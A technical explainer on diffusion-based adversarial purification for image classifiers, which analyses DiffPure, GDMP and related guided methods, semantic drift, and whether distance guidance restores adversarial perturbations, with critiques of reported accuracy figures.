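# Guided diffusion purification: keeping an image's class while removing an adversarial perturbation

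## How noising and denoising an image can change its label

Diffusion purification aims to protect an image classifier from deliberately altered inputs. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic images by gradually removing the noise. The defender adds some noise to each incoming image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and gives the rebuilt image to the classifier. This is meant to remove the attacker's alteration along with the noise. But the rebuilt image is a new image, and the classifier sometimes labels it incorrectly. Guided versions of the method try to prevent this by steering the noise removal, often towards the incoming image. Because that image also contains the attack, the central question about guided purification is whether the steering restores the attack.

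### The attack and the accuracy figures

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an image x that an attacker chooses so that the classifier mislabels x_adv = x + δ. Experiments limit the size of δ, commonly to 8/255 per pixel, which means the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A change this small is hard to see.

The usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classifier's error depends on each pixel, takes a small step that raises the error, pulls any value that has gone past the cap back to it, and repeats. When a purifier f stands in front of the classifier g, the attacker's full problem is the one that Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, write down for any defence that processes images first:

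max L(g(f(x + δ)), y) over all δ within the cap

Here y is the true label and L is the classifier's loss. PGD only approximates this maximum, so accuracy under a PGD attack is an upper bound on accuracy under a better attack.

A preprocessor-blind attack leaves f out of the problem. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes an adversary who has full knowledge of the classifier and no information about the purifier. An adaptive attack includes f, which is hard in practice because a diffusion purifier runs a large network many times and draws fresh noise on every run. To get around the first difficulty, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a gradient that is hard to compute with an easy substitute. In its simplest form, BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. To handle the randomness, the attacker can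 use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws so that δ works against the defence's typical behaviour and not just a single run.

Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly after purification. Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images, and it means little unless the attack is specified.

### Noising, denoising and DiffPure

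The notation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Their forward process adds Gaussian noise over T = 1000 steps, with a variance β_t at step t that rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, since a single formula gives the noised image at any step:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β_i) over all steps up to t. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, as Ho and colleagues scale them, the weights at step 100 are about 0.95 on the image and 0.32 on the noise. By step 500 they are about 0.28 on the image and 0.96 on the noise.

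The reverse process goes back one step at a time. A trained network ε_θ estimates the noise in x_t, and the next, slightly cleaner image is a random draw from a Gaussian:

x_{t−1} ~ N(μ, Σ), with μ = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t)

In a simple version, the variance Σ is β_t for every pixel. Each step draws fresh noise, so two runs on the same input produce different images.

Yoon and colleagues had already combined noising with a learned denoiser in 2021. Their purifier without added noise stopped most attacks but was vulnerable to one that estimated gradients through the whole purification. They then added Gaussian noise to the image before purifying it, to "screen out" the smaller adversarial perturbation, and averaged the classifier's outputs over several runs.

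*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the version that most later work starts from. DiffPure noises the received image to a chosen level t*, runs the reverse process from there down to zero, and classifies the result. The reverse process is unguided, so the rebuilt image depends on the received one only through the noised image at t*. The classifier needs no retraining. The paper gives the noise level as a fraction of the full schedule, using 0.1 on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes) and 0.15 on ImageNet (much larger pictures in a thousand classes), which correspond to steps 100 and 150 out of 1000.

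On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 cap, Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% standard accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. The best classifier of the same architecture trained on attacked images, without extra data, reached 65.24% robust accuracy. Other groups have since measured much lower robust accuracy for the purification method. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, list re-measurements of 46.84% and 45.83%, and one of 16.8% in a setting where randomness no longer hinders the attacker. *FlowPure* (2025) reports that every purifier it tested, including its own, did well against preprocessor-blind attacks but collapsed under fully adaptive ones.

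### Residual perturbation and semantic drift

A label flip, meaning a purified image that receives a label other than the true one, can come about because the attack survived or because the purifier itself changed what the picture shows. To see how, put an attacked image into the noising formula, as Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, do:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √ᾱ_t · δ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

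Noising multiplies the image x and the adversarial perturbation δ by the same factor, so no noise level shrinks the perturbation relative to the image. More noise only makes both harder to recover.

When the noise is too weak, some of δ reaches the output as residual perturbation. At step 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 at each pixel, well above the perturbation's cap of 8/255, or about 0.06 on the −1 to 1 scale. But δ is a coordinated pattern over thousands of values, and along the direction of that pattern it is much larger than the noise. The PGD perturbations that Liu and Wei measured on CIFAR-10 had an overall length (the root of the summed squares) of about 1.08 on a 0 to 1 scale. Rescaled and multiplied by √ᾱ_t, that is about 2.0, while the noise still has a standard deviation of only 0.32 along any single direction. Much of the pattern therefore survives in the noised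 image. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the general objection to DiffPure that the perturbation persists in the noised image and can pass into the purified one. The reverse process must then do much of the removal, which it tends to do by replacing unusual fine structure with the kind found in the clean photographs of its training set.

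Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of noised attacked images and noised clean images never increases as t grows. This supports using more noise, but the result applies to whole distributions, so it does not give a noise level at which a particular image is safe.

Too much noise can change an image's label even without an attack. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added different levels of noise to 10,000 ImageNet photographs and denoised them with a model that takes no class label. They then used a separate classifier to compare the results with the originals, measuring similarity both in its early layers and at its output. At low noise levels, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. Near the middle of the noise schedule, the similarity of the outputs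 dropped sharply because the images now showed something else. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, declined smoothly, and some features of the original image remained in the new object. In one example, a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights.

One explanation comes from a toy model in which a class label at the root of a tree generates a few high-level features, each of which generates lower-level ones, down to the pixels. The best possible denoising for such data can be computed exactly. In a very deep tree, the chance of recovering the class label drops sharply at a threshold noise level, while the chance of recovering low-level features falls gradually. A purified image may therefore keep much of the input's colour and texture but belong to another class. This loss or change of class-relevant content is called semantic drift.

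The threshold varies between diffusion models. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) puts it at about 0.6 of the schedule for ImageNet, in a similar test. In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found it near 0.5 for DiT-XL, an ImageNet model, and very close to 1 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a text-to-image model. They attribute the difference to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium being more powerful. Part of the difference may arise only because the two models add noise on different schedules, so the same fraction of the schedule does not correspond to the same amount of noise.

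Drift is still a concern at the 0.1 or 0.15 that DiffPure uses, even though all these thresholds are well above those values. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered DiffPure's standard accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%. This is probably because a sharp threshold describes the typical image. Sclocchi and colleagues plot the most common similarity value at each noise level, which hides a minority of images whose class depends on fine detail. Small images also have less detail to lose.

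The same change of t* raised robust accuracy under a BPDA and EOT attack from 77.43% to 81.40% but lowered standard accuracy by two points. Over a wider range of levels, Nie and colleagues found that standard accuracy falls steadily while robust accuracy rises and then falls, with the best level between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the attack. One would expect this pattern if a single number controls both causes of error. Low settings leave residual perturbation and high settings add drift, and past the peak the drift causes more errors on attacked images than the extra noise prevents.

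Nie and colleagues also bound the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the size of δ plus two terms that grow with t*, which is their formal reason for keeping the noise low. The bound allows purification to move an attacked image further from the clean one, and Liu and Wei measured this on CIFAR-10, where the average distance rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it with the standard random reverse process. A purified image can still get the right label at that distance if the classifier ignores the new differences.

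### Telling the two causes apart

Robust accuracy alone cannot distinguish semantic drift from a surviving perturbation, since both end in a wrong label. To separate them, one can purify an unattacked and an attacked copy of each image that the classifier labels correctly without a purifier. If the unattacked copy gets a wrong label, the cause is semantic drift, because there was no perturbation to survive. If only the attacked copy gets a wrong label, the perturbation caused the error. If both do, drift alone was enough to cause an error, and the pair doesn't show whether δ survived purification.

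The purifier's random noise can distort the comparison. Liu and Wei estimate that this noise affects the output about 170 times as strongly as small changes to the input do. When they fixed the input and varied the noise, the directions in which purification moved the image had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.93 when they fixed the noise and varied the input. The tester should therefore give both copies in a pair the same noise at every step and repeat the test with many different draws, so that label changes caused by chance aren't counted as successful attacks.

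The unattacked half of the test is useful on its own. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a defence loses on unattacked inputs, which they call its clean cost, for a model that answers questions about text in photographs. One purifier lowered accuracy by 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four separate draws, and by 4.0 points when they took the most frequent answer out of twenty. So some of the drift is random variation between draws, which a vote can cancel. Shrinking the photograph to 256 × 256 pixels before purifying raised the loss to 35.7 points. Most of that damage comes from the resizing, but a careless test would attribute it to the diffusion model.

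An adaptive attacker, who computes δ through the purifier, may find a pattern that steers the reverse process towards another class. The paired test correctly attributes such a label change to the perturbation, but a search for traces of δ in the purified pixels might find very little.

### Guidance as an extra gradient

Guidance adds a second control, inside the reverse process. Suppose the rebuilt image should satisfy some condition c. By Bayes' rule,

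p(x_t | c) = p(x_t) · p(c | x_t) / p(c)

Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to x_t removes p(c), which does not depend on the image:

∇ log p(x_t | c) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(c | x_t)

The first term on the right is the score, the direction in which noised images become more probable. The diffusion model already provides it as −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t). The second term is the guidance.

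Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, derive what the extra term does to one reverse step. Unguided, the logarithm of the step's density is −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) plus a constant. When the steps are small, log p(c | x) is nearly linear close to μ, so (x − μ)ᵀ g can replace it, where g is its gradient there. Adding the two expressions and completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same variance and a shifted mean:

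x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + s · Σ · g, Σ)

The derivation gives s = 1, but in practice the guidance strength s can be set freely. Raising it amounts to replacing p(c | x) with its s-th power, which favours the images that fit c best. The factor Σ also affects how far the gradient moves the image. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, β_t is about twenty times larger at step 100 than at step 1, so with a constant s the same gradient moves the image far more at the start of a purification than at the end.

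Dhariwal and Nichol wanted to generate pictures of a class that the user names, so their c was a label y. They trained a classifier on noised images and used the gradient of log p(y | x_t). With s = 1 and the label "Pembroke Welsh corgi", the samples were unconvincing. In such early trials, the classifier gave the requested classes a probability of about 50% for pictures that did not show them. With s = 10 the corgis looked like corgis, but the samples were less varied. Recall, which measures how much of the real range of images the samples cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. A follow-up paper, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), says that this kind of sampling can be read as an attempt to confuse the classifier with a gradient-based adversarial attack.

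Unlike an image generator, a purifier isn't given the correct label, and it has no clean image to aim for. It must build the condition c from the attacked image or from a model's guess. GDMP, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses the attacked image itself as the condition, so the gradient pulls towards both the clean image x and the perturbation δ. Other methods use a classifier's confidence in its own guess, but on an attacked image that guess may be the label the attacker wanted.

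## Guiding the reverse process by pixel distance to the input

GDMP uses the attacked image as its guide because the defender has no image closer to the clean one. Since δ is small, a purified image that stays near the attacked one also stays near the clean one. Wang and colleagues recognized that guidance that is too strong also brings back the adversarial perturbation. Much of their design concerns how to measure closeness and how strongly to guide each step.

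### Short runs and guided steps

The method also repeats the purification, which works without any guidance. The defender adds noise to the received image up to a modest step, runs the reverse process to zero, and repeats both steps on the output. A later run can remove what an earlier run left of δ, and no single run adds enough noise to wipe out the content. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that several short runs gave higher accuracy than one long run. Accuracy fell again when they kept adding runs, because each run introduces some drift.

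Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured that cost for an unguided purifier on ImageNet, with noise up to step 200 and adversarial perturbations capped at 4/255. They tried two attacks on each version of the purifier. Under the more damaging one, running the purifier a second time raised robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00% but lowered standard accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06%.

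Guidance is the part of GDMP that should limit such drift. Wang and colleagues take over the guided reverse step of Dhariwal and Nichol, whose extra term is the gradient of log p(c | x_t), and make the received image x_adv the condition c. For a class label, a trained classifier can supply this probability. No such model exists for the probability of an attacked image given a half-purified one, so they assume a form for it, which they call heuristic:

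p(x_adv | x_t) = exp(−s · D(x_t, x_adv,t)) / Z

Here D is a distance, s is the guidance strength and Z is a normalising constant. The reference image x_adv,t is the input image noised to the same step t as x_t, the image being purified. Without this added noise, D would mostly measure the noise in x_t. Under this formula, the probability of x_t falls exponentially as its distance from the reference grows.

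Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to x_t removes Z:

∇ log p(x_adv | x_t) = −s · ∇D(x_t, x_adv,t)

Putting this into the guided step gives

x_{t−1} ~ N(μ − s · Σ · ∇D(x_t, x_adv,t), Σ)

At each step, the defender adds noise to the received image to match step t, runs the diffusion network on x_t to get μ and Σ, computes the gradient of the distance, shifts μ against that gradient, and samples the next image. The gradient does not pass through the diffusion network, so this guidance adds little computation.

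### Squared error and structural similarity

Wang and colleagues tried two distances. Mean squared error averages the squared differences over all N colour values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Its gradient is simple:

∇D = (2/N) · (x_t − x_adv,t)

With Σ = β_t, each guided step therefore moves the image a fraction 2sβ_t/N of the way towards the reference. This limits the strength s, because the step overshoots the reference if the fraction exceeds 1, and the shift leaves the image further from the reference than before if it exceeds 2. Strengths also do not carry over between implementations that average the squared differences and those that sum them, because summing makes the shift 3,072 times as large at the same s.

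The alternative is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images u and v window by window:

SSIM(u, v) = (2m_u m_v + c₁)(2σ_uv + c₂) / ((m_u² + m_v² + c₁)(σ_u² + σ_v² + c₂))

Within each window, m is an image's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and σ_uv is the covariance of the two images. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Since a guidance distance must fall as the images become more alike, Wang and colleagues use the negative of the index.

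SSIM changes little under a slight overall brightening, which affects only the term with the means, but it drops when the local pattern changes. This helps a defender keep edges and textures, but it may also help the attacker, because δ is itself a pattern of fine local changes. A smooth region such as sky has little variance of its own, so δ can account for much of the local pattern there near the end of the reverse process, when little noise remains. Guiding the sample to match that pattern then also makes it match δ.

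### How hard to pull at each step

Wang and colleagues vary the strength with the step:

s_t = a · 3√(1 − ᾱ_t) / (γ√ᾱ_t)

The cap on the perturbation is γ, and a is a constant chosen by trial. Almost all Gaussian values lie within three standard deviations of zero, so 3√(1 − ᾱ_t) is roughly the largest noise value at a pixel of the reference. The largest perturbation at a pixel is γ√ᾱ_t. The guidance strength is proportional to the ratio of these two values. Wang and colleagues argue that strong guidance is safe at high steps because noise hides δ in the reference. Near the end of the reverse process, the reference has little noise left to hide δ, so the guidance has to be weak.

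On the standard linear schedule with γ = 8/255, the noise at step 36 has a standard deviation of about 0.127 and the image has a weight of about 0.992, so s_36 ≈ 12a. At step 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so s_1 ≈ a. The variance β_t also falls from about 0.0008 at step 36 to 0.0001 at step 1, so the same gradient moves the image about 100 times as far at step 36 as at step 1. With a = 1, guidance at step 36 would move the image about 2% of the way to the reference if it used summed squared error, but only about six millionths of the way if it used averaged squared error.

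The guidance strength also depends on the scale of the pixel values. On the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1, the same cap is 16/255, which halves the strengths to about 6a and 0.5a. Within one implementation this makes no difference, because a can be chosen to compensate. But anyone who copies a from another implementation may double or halve the guidance without noticing. Wang and colleagues say that a depends on the image resolution and the distance, but they don't give its value. Their printed formula for β_t also omits the starting value of 0.0001, so following it literally gives no guidance at step 1.

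The schedule also requires the defender to guess γ. If the defender assumes 8/255 and the attacker uses 16/255, the guidance is twice as strong as it would be with the correct γ.

A more serious problem is that the rule compares noise and perturbation one pixel at a time and ignores the pattern that δ forms across the image. Along the direction of that pattern, the perturbations that Liu and Wei measured would be about 17 times as large as the noise at step 36, where the schedule is supposed to have added enough noise to hide them.

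Noise in the reference may not protect against δ over many steps. If the defender draws fresh noise at every step, its effects on the image largely cancel out, while δ keeps pulling in the same direction. For squared error, the gradient averaged over the reference's noise is exactly the gradient for a noiseless reference, √ᾱ_t · (x + δ). The small size of s_t, rather than the noise, then limits the pull towards δ, but it also weakens the pull towards the clean image x.

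### The results of 2022

In the main CIFAR-10 test, Wang and colleagues ran a preprocessor-blind PGD attack with the 8/255 cap against a WideResNet-28-10, a standard image classifier with 36.5 million parameters. They then purified the attacked images in four runs of 36 steps each.

| Defence | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| GDMP without guidance | 93.5% | 88.74% |
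| GDMP with squared error | 93.5% | 90.06% |
| GDMP with structural similarity | 93.5% | 90.10% |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy here came from noising and denoising. Guidance added about 1.3 points, or some 130 of the 10,000 test images, which is probably too many to be chance. The results for the two distances differ by four images, too few to favor either one.

Judging by the standard accuracies, there was little drift to repair. Purification lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 1.6 points, a net loss of about 160 images. On attacked images the unguided purifier lost another 4.8 points, which must come from the perturbation. If guidance worked by reducing drift, standard accuracy should have risen along with robust accuracy, but it is the same in all three rows. Wang and colleagues report the same figure, 93.50%, for a different setting with two runs of 50 steps. They may have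 measured standard accuracy once and reused the number. If so, the table cannot show whether guidance reduced drift.

Lee and Kim measured the three versions separately on 512 test images. Standard accuracy was 87.70% without guidance, 89.96% with squared error and 93.75% with structural similarity. In their tests, unguided purification reduced standard accuracy far more than the original table suggests, and guidance recovered much of the loss.

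Guidance should help most at noise levels where an unguided purifier often changes the class. When Wang and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 accuracy against the number of noising steps, the guided purifier stayed accurate as the steps increased and clearly outperformed the unguided one. This is a better argument for distance guidance than the 1.3 points at step 36, because it suggests that a defender can use more noise against δ and still keep the content. The extra noise may not remove δ permanently, though, since the guidance keeps pulling the sample towards an image that contains it.

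For an adaptive test, Wang and colleagues used two runs of 50 steps. Robust accuracy was 79.57% under BPDA with EOT and 100 attack iterations, and 87.44% under an attack that estimates gradients by querying the defence at many random points around the image. They did not run either attack on the unguided purifier, so these figures do not show how much guidance contributed.

On ImageNet, they shortened the schedule from 1,000 steps to 250 by skipping steps, and noised the image for 45 steps. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), they used a single run. If the 45 refers to the shortened schedule, it corresponds to about step 180 of the original, slightly above the level DiffPure uses.

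With a ResNet-50 classifier and a cap of 4/255, robust accuracy under preprocessor-blind PGD was 68.78%, against a standard accuracy of 70.17%. With the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 70.94% and 73.71%. A PGD attack targeting random wrong labels with a cap of 16/255 lowered the ResNet-152's accuracy by only 0.26 points. An attack with four times the cap should do more damage, so this one probably did not get through the purifier. Under BPDA with the same 16/255 cap, accuracy was 68.8% on 5,000 randomly chosen images.

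The only unguided ImageNet result is in an appendix on skipping steps, where the 250-step schedule reached 67.77% under PGD. Wang and colleagues don't name the classifier or the cap for that test. If both were the same as in the ResNet-50 test, guidance added about one point on ImageNet as well. These figures were all reported in 2022, and stronger attacks by other groups later cut both the CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet figures sharply.

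### Starting from pure noise

GDMP begins each run from the noised input, so δ enters the reverse process through both the starting image and the guidance. (Dai and colleagues describe the method as starting from random noise, but Wang and colleagues' published algorithm does not.) A defender can keep δ out of the starting image by choosing one that contains nothing of the input.

Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, guide the reverse process by squared pixel error. They start from pure Gaussian noise and let guidance supply all the content. They argue that a noised input "still carries corrupted structures", which can trap the reverse process in regions where the classifier is easy to fool. At every step, they add fresh noise to the received image and pull the sample towards the result. They considered measuring distance with a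 neural network's features, but decided against it because an attacker could target that network too.

Dai and colleagues argue for full noise because, by Nie and colleagues' result, the divergence is smallest at the end of the schedule. The argument is sound for the starting image, but it leaves out the guidance, which reintroduces x + δ at every step. The guidance also has to shape the image much more than in GDMP. Wu and colleagues use GDMP's strength formula without the factor of 3. On the standard linear schedule with a cap of 8/255, their version gives about 5,000a at step 1000 and 0.3a at step 1. A later purifier, *MimicDiffusion* (2023), also starts from noise and omits guidance from the last, small steps to avoid adding perturbation.

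In their main test, Wu and colleagues report 91.40% standard and 89.62% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50, under preprocessor-blind PGD with the 8/255 cap. This is close to GDMP's 90.10%, though the classifiers differ. The direct comparison of starting points comes from a separate experiment:

| Starting image | Guidance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Yes | 91.89% |
| Noised input | Yes | 83.68% |
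| Noised input | No | 79.54% |

The attack in this comparison is extremely weak. It is preprocessor-blind, and its limit of 8/255 applies to the overall length of δ rather than to each colour value separately, as is usual. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, such a perturbation changes each one by about 0.14 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so saving the image with whole-number colour values would erase it. Lee and Kim, like Nie and colleagues, allow a length of 0.5 in attacks limited by overall length, about 16 times as much.

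The differences in the table therefore mostly reflect semantic drift. Guidance clearly reduces drift. It adds four points when the process starts from the noised input, and the version that relies entirely on guidance scores highest. But δ is so small that a purifier that returned its input unchanged would probably also score well. Stronger guidance brings the output closer to a copy of the input, which this test does not penalise.

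Another detail suggests that the guidance was very strong. The experiment used only the first 1,000 steps of a 5,000-step diffusion model. Wu and colleagues give the noise at step 2,000 as 0.59 in another experiment, apparently with the same model. For step 1,000, the network would then have been trained on images with less noise than that, in which most of the picture is still visible. If Wu and colleagues followed their printed algorithm, they gave it pure noise instead, which left it little to restore, and nearly everything in the result must have come from the received image through the guidance.

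### Two results at chance level

In the same set of experiments, Wu and colleagues varied a parameter η that scales the random noise in each reverse step. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary random process, and η = 0 makes it deterministic. Robust accuracy fell to 10.03% at η = 0, which looks like a collapsed defence. They conclude that less randomness makes the purifier more fragile under PGD.

Their own formula points to a different cause. The guidance shift is s · Σ · ∇D, and Σ is the variance of the sampling noise, which is proportional to η². Lowering η therefore weakens the guidance as well:

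| η | Guidance relative to η = 1 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.03% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 11.23% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 86.34% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 90.68% |
| 1 | 100% | 91.41% |

At η = 0 the guidance disappears. The reverse process then turns random noise into an image unrelated to the input, and with ten classes such images get the right label about 10% of the time. A successful attack would normally push accuracy well below chance, as PGD did in reducing the bare WideResNet to 0.00%. The attacker here also computed δ without the purifier, so a deterministic purifier gave the attack no advantage. Failed generation is therefore a much more likely explanation than a successful attack. Testing the effect of randomness alone would require raising s as η falls to keep the product of s and Σ constant. This is impossible at η = 0 unless the guidance term is rewritten without Σ.

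The other collapse came from skipping steps. Robust accuracy was 91.89% with 200 reverse steps and 91.41% with 50, but 9.17% with 25. Wu and colleagues say the model needs a certain number of steps to produce a sensible image, so this was also a failure of generation. Experiments with DiffPure in *ADBM* (2024) support this explanation, since using fewer reverse steps significantly lowered accuracy on unattacked images as well as robustness.

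However, a gradual loss of image quality does not easily explain a drop from 91% at 50 steps to 9% at 25, though overshooting might. Halving the number of steps roughly doubles Σ at each step, which also roughly doubles the fraction of the distance to the reference that a guided step covers. If that fraction passed 2, the errors would grow from one step to the next and ruin the image. This is a guess, because Wu and colleagues give no value for a. Purifying unattacked images at 25 steps and η = 0 would settle whether the attack played any part, because if generation itself failed, accuracy on those images would also be near 10%.

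### Choosing the settings in order

A defender has to choose a noise level, a starting point, a distance measure and a guidance strength, and it makes sense to choose them in that order. The noise level determines how much drift needs repair, the starting point determines how much content the guidance must supply, and the distance measure sets the units of the guidance strength.

The noise level should be set with guidance off, because guidance can make a bad choice harder to notice. Lee and Kim tested noise levels this way on CIFAR-10, using five reverse steps and an attack computed through the purifier. As the noise level increased from step 30 to step 300, standard accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until about step 200 and then declined. Purification can also be split across several runs. Lee and Kim got their best results from eight unguided runs, with four to step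 30, two to step 50 and two to step 125. When the noise is too weak, the purified image looks just like the input, and the classifier still mislabels the attacked copy but labels the unattacked one correctly. When the noise is too strong, the purifier returns a sharp, natural-looking image of something else, even if the input was not attacked.

Starting the reverse process from the noised input is the safer default, because the image's content survives there even if the guidance is badly set. Starting from pure noise makes sense if attacked copies are still misclassified with guidance off at every noise level that preserves the class, since this means δ is reaching the output through the starting image. Too little guidance is easy to detect in a pure-noise purifier, because repeated runs on one input produce unrelated pictures and accuracy on unattacked images is near chance.

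The two distances are hard to compare fairly because the same value of a has a different effect with each. They can be compared by adjusting a separately until both give the same standard accuracy, then measuring robust accuracy under an adaptive attack. The gradients also suggest what to look for in the images. The gradient of squared error is proportional to each pixel difference, so it corrects large colour errors first. Structural similarity may leave a slight shift in brightness or colour even when outlines and textures match closely. If faint grain from the attacked image reappears in smooth areas, the guidance is restoring detail that the purifier should remove.

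The defender sets the guidance strength last, starting from zero. If it is too low, the output is the same as the unguided purifier's and the drift remains. If it is too high, standard accuracy approaches that of the classifier without purification, but attacked images return to their wrong labels. At far higher strengths, guided steps overshoot and both clean and attacked images break up into noise or extreme colours. Changing the number of reverse steps or the sampling randomness later alters Σ, so the defender then has to set the strength again.

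## Whether distance guidance restores the perturbation

At each guided step, GDMP moves the image a small fraction of the way towards a noised copy of the attacked image. The attacked image is the sum of the clean image x and the adversarial perturbation δ, so a step that restores some fraction of x also restores the same fraction of δ. This follows from the formula, but only experiments can show how much of δ remains in the final image, and the most informative ones so far are evidence against guidance.

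### Equal weights for the image and the perturbation

With averaged squared error, a guided step covers a fraction k_t = 2s_tβ_t/N of the distance to the reference image. The guidance therefore adds this to the mean of the step:

k_t · (√ᾱ_t · x + √ᾱ_t · δ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε′ − x_t)

Here ε′ is the noise in the reference. The clean image and the perturbation have the same coefficient, k_t√ᾱ_t. A higher guidance strength increases both contributions by the same factor, so no strength changes their ratio. A schedule for s_t doesn't change it either, because it only varies k_t across steps.

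If the defender draws new noise ε′ at every step, the noise hides δ less well as the steps add up. Over n equal pulls, the contribution of δ grows in proportion to n, but the typical size of the noise contribution grows only in proportion to √n. After 36 equal pulls, δ is therefore six times as large relative to the noise as after one. GDMP's pulls are far from equal, which weakens the effect. If the defender draws the noise once and reuses it, the noise doesn't cancel across steps, although its weight still shrinks towards the end of the reverse process.

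This derivation adds up the contributions of the guided steps but ignores the effect of later denoising. The remaining denoising steps may remove what an early guided step adds to the image, whereas no steps remain to remove what the last one adds. This is a good reason for GDMP's guidance to fade out, but fading protects against δ only if the diffusion model can distinguish δ from the content that the guidance was meant to restore.

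The model's means of doing so is its prior, that is, what it has learned about clean images. A toy calculation shows how the prior and the guidance compete. Take one direction in the space of images and measure everything along it as a deviation from the average clean image. Suppose that clean images follow a bell curve with variance v along this direction, and that the purifier settles on the value z that best balances the prior against a pull of strength w towards the attacked image. Then z minimises

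z² / (2v) + w · (z − x − δ)² / 2

and the solution is

z = wv / (1 + wv) · (x + δ)

With w = 10, the purifier keeps 91% of x + δ along a direction in which clean images vary a lot (v = 1), but only 9% along one in which they hardly vary (v = 0.01). The prior can therefore remove δ to the extent that δ lies along directions in which clean images hardly vary. At w = 1,000 the figures are 99.9% and 91%, so strong guidance overrides the prior in both directions. An attacker who knows the purifier can also build δ from directions that the purifier preserves. Real images don't follow a bell curve, and a real reverse process samples at random, so these percentages illustrate the trade-off between guidance and the prior but don't predict the result for any actual purifier.

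### The pull on a single pixel

Take a pixel with a clean value of 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, which the attacker has raised to 0.53. This is just inside the 8/255 cap. Under squared error, the pull on the pixel is proportional to its distance from the reference:

| Current estimate | Distance to the clean value | Distance to the attacked value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| 0.51 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
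| 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

The two distances always differ by δ = 0.03. When the pixel is at 0.42, this difference does little harm because both references pull the pixel up. When the pixel is at 0.51, the clean reference would pull it down, but the defender has only the attacked reference, which pulls it up.

In the first and last rows, the clean and attacked references give the same direction and differ only in distance, so a guidance rule that ignored distance would treat them alike. This is the idea behind a purifier designed to keep distance guidance and leave out δ.

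### Keeping only the direction

*MimicDiffusion* is motivated by the same objection to squared error. It tries to make the reverse process follow the path it would take if the reference were the clean image, which the defender never sees. The method starts from pure Gaussian noise, so the received image affects the result only through the guidance.

GDMP compares two noised images. Here the comparison is between the received image and the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture:

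x̂_t = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

With squared error, the gradient of the distance is 2(x̂_t − x − δ) multiplied by the derivative of x̂_t with respect to x_t, so the gradient contains the perturbation δ. The remedy is to use the Manhattan distance, which sums the absolute differences over all colour values. Its derivative for each value is +1 if the estimate is above the reference and −1 if it is below, whatever the size of the gap.

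In the supporting lemma, ξ is a number larger than any single change in δ. If every colour value in the estimate differs from its clean value by more than ξ, the clean and attacked references give exactly the same gradient. *MimicDiffusion* calls this the long-range case. In the short-range case, where at least one value is within ξ of its clean value, the lemma does not determine how the two gradients are related.

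In the pixel example, the sign at 0.42 is the same for both references, so δ has no effect, but at 0.51 the signs are opposite. They differ only while the estimate is between the clean value, 0.50, and the attacked value, 0.53, but guidance moves the pixel past the clean value into that range from below, or down to 0.53 from above. If guidance ran for long enough with no prior to oppose it, the pixel would end at the attacked value, as it would under squared error.

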